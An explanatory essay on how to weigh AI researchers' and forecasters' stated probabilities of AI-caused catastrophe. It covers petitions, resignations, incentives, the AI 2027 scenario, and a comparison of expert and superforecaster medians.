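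A small number of signatures is therefore poor evidence that few people agree. A large number is easy to read too much into. The 1,200 signatories had seen much of the same news and talked to one another, so their signatures are not 1,200 independent pieces of evidence. In a team where nearly everyone has signed, refusing may also attract more attention than signing. Nor can readers tell from a signature how likely the signer thinks a catastrophe is, since a researcher who puts the chance at 2 percent and one who puts it at 60 percent may both want a slowdown.

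Private conversations suggest that many employees already held such views. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", a colleague wrote in a staff group chat that everyone there had been saying the same thing. According to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), some employees then began urging top executives to pause. But people choose whom they chat with, and a member who disagreed with Coxon may have kept quiet in the group for the same reasons that others kept quiet in public.

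### Does alarm pay?

Sceptics often suspect, plausibly, that AI researchers exaggerate the danger because it brings them money and attention. A high estimate of the risk makes a safety researcher's work seem more important, and funders who fear AI are more likely to pay for it. A company that warns about its product's power is also advertising it. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, complain that a few powerful voices dominate public debate and that this debate highlights extreme promises and threats.

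But people can also gain from dismissing the danger. Companies preparing to sell shares have reason to reassure investors and regulators, and a well-known sceptic can expect calls from journalists who want a second opinion. Nearly one in four workers in the Movchan survey thought their company overstated what its AI could do, and such hype can attract investment whether or not anyone mentions danger. People on both sides have motives, but knowing this doesn't tell us whether those motives changed their answers.

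Some people suspect that warnings about AI are really advertising. That motive could explain why a chief executive says that AI may transform or endanger the world, but not why an employee would accuse her own company of recklessness, the kind of criticism that contracts at Google DeepMind forbade.

Resigning to give a warning is stronger evidence of sincerity, because people who resign give up a salary and perhaps shares. *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels left Google DeepMind over the pace of AI development. Chughtai warned that AI might be advancing faster than research on how to control it, and Engels warned that advanced systems could do serious harm within five years. AIWI has collected the stories of six named whistleblowers from AI and large technology companies, along with 16 anonymous reports, and describes what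 they lost and achieved by speaking up.

Sincere people can still be wrong, and those who resign are not typical. Suppose 4,000 researchers have looked at the same evidence and one in 200 is so alarmed that she quits. The public will hear 20 sincere warnings and nothing from the other 3,980. To weigh those warnings, it would need to know how many people considered the question and stayed, and why. Resigning also does less harm to a career if other employers value people who have taken a public stand.

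Researchers who stay at AI companies can be sincere too. In 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit, published video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10 percent or more, and said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. His colleague Mary Phuong told viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory paid her. So at least some employees can give alarming estimates under their own names. But Palisade found its speakers through personal contacts, and an unusually large share came from safety teams, so the interviews can't show how many other employees would have said the same or felt able to say it.

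*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, describes AI transforming the world within a few years. In the comments on *Broad Timelines*, one reader asked why they had chosen 2027 when Kokotajlo's median had by then moved to 2028 and a co-author's was 2031. The reader found the choice slightly disingenuous and feared that the public would dismiss the authors once 2027 had passed. A co-author replied that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, that changing a nearly finished draft would have been a lot of work, and that they had not explicitly considered how widely the story would spread. Someone who saw only the title could easily have thought the date was chosen to attract attention, though by the co-author's account it was an earlier estimate they had not updated.

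The title also hid how uncertain Kokotajlo was. Ord points out that his 80 percent range for one kind of advanced AI ran from 2027 to after 2050. A range that wide may be honest, but later events are also very unlikely to discredit it.

### Experts and superforecasters

Estimates of the danger vary greatly depending on who gives them. The answers below come from a December 2024 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, from the February 2026 summit, and from a 2022 tournament on existential risks. In the tournament, AI experts competed alongside *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests.

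| Group | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | 10% |
| Guests at the summit, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |

The questions differ, so only the last two rows are directly comparable. Response rates also matter. Smartmania reports that 1,489 people answered the AI Impacts question, but only about a tenth of the researchers contacted took part in the survey. If 30 percent of all researchers would put the risk at 10 percent or more, and they were three times as likely to reply as the others, they would make up 56 percent of the replies. The median reply would then be at least 10 percent, even though most researchers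 would give a lower number.

AI researchers can look alarmed or calm depending on how a survey question is worded. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked over 4,000 of them what worried them most about AI, only 3 percent named existential risk. But a researcher who thinks catastrophe has a 10 percent chance can still worry more about misinformation or job losses, which she may regard as nearly certain.

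In the tournament, the median expert's estimate was about eight times the median superforecaster's. At least three different explanations would produce the same medians, so the gap alone doesn't show that experts exaggerate to please their field or that superforecasters lack the technical knowledge to see the danger.

- Experts have better evidence. Both groups start at 0.38 percent, and the experts have seen evidence that is about eight times as likely to exist if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. Their honest estimate is then 3 percent.
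- Worried people become experts. Everyone has equally good evidence, but opinions vary, with a median of 0.38 percent and a typical spread of a factor of ten in either direction. If everyone above about 0.8 percent goes to work on AI risk, the median in the field is 3 percent.
- Both groups misreport. Everyone privately believes 1 percent. Experts triple it because their colleagues admire concern, and superforecasters cut it by more than 60 percent because theirs admire restraint.

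Superforecasters are used to having their answers checked. But they earned their reputations on questions that resolved within months or a few years, where the safest guess is often that little will change. The habit of expecting little change might mislead them about an unprecedented technology, or it might be something the experts lack. Nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction, so the superforecasters' past accuracy can't show which is true.

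Further evidence could distinguish the three explanations. If experts merely had better evidence, superforecasters should have moved toward them on hearing it, yet the groups hardly converged during months of discussion in the tournament. This counts against the first explanation only if the groups understood and trusted one another's arguments. Researchers could test the second explanation by asking students for estimates before they choose a career, and the third by randomly assigning some people to sign their answers.

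Estimates varied far more within the groups than between them. Excluding those of seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90 percent of the tournament's estimates ranged from about one in a million to 37 percent. It is therefore hard to predict someone's estimate from whether she is an expert or a superforecaster.

### Reading a stated probability

A reader can begin to assess a forecaster's estimate of AI risk by asking who judges her. Her funder, her employer and the press may want different things from her, and she may depend on more than one of them. Her estimate is most informative when it would disappoint the people she depends on. If a safety organisation's newest recruit gives a 20 percent chance of extinction, that reveals less about her evidence than the same estimate from someone whose colleagues all dismiss the idea.

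When a forecaster signs her forecast, readers can check her earlier forecasts and her interests, but she also has a reason to please her audience. If she has given a different number anonymously or in private, the difference between the two is more informative than either number alone, provided she was answering the same question with the same evidence.

How much a forecaster's number adds to the others also depends on whether she saw them before writing down her own. If she didn't, a reader can treat her number as separate evidence, after allowing for anything the forecasters had all read. Seeing the others first may make her number more accurate, but averaging it with theirs will then count some of the evidence twice. Few surveys record whether forecasters saw other forecasts first, although one extra question would be enough.

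Finally, a reader can ask what a researcher or forecaster would have lost by giving a different answer. If she would have lost nothing, she probably had little reason to hide her opinion, though she may also have given it little thought. If she would have lost her job, her agreement with her employer is weak evidence of what she believes. Disagreement would be much stronger evidence, but the reader would still have to find out why she holds that view.
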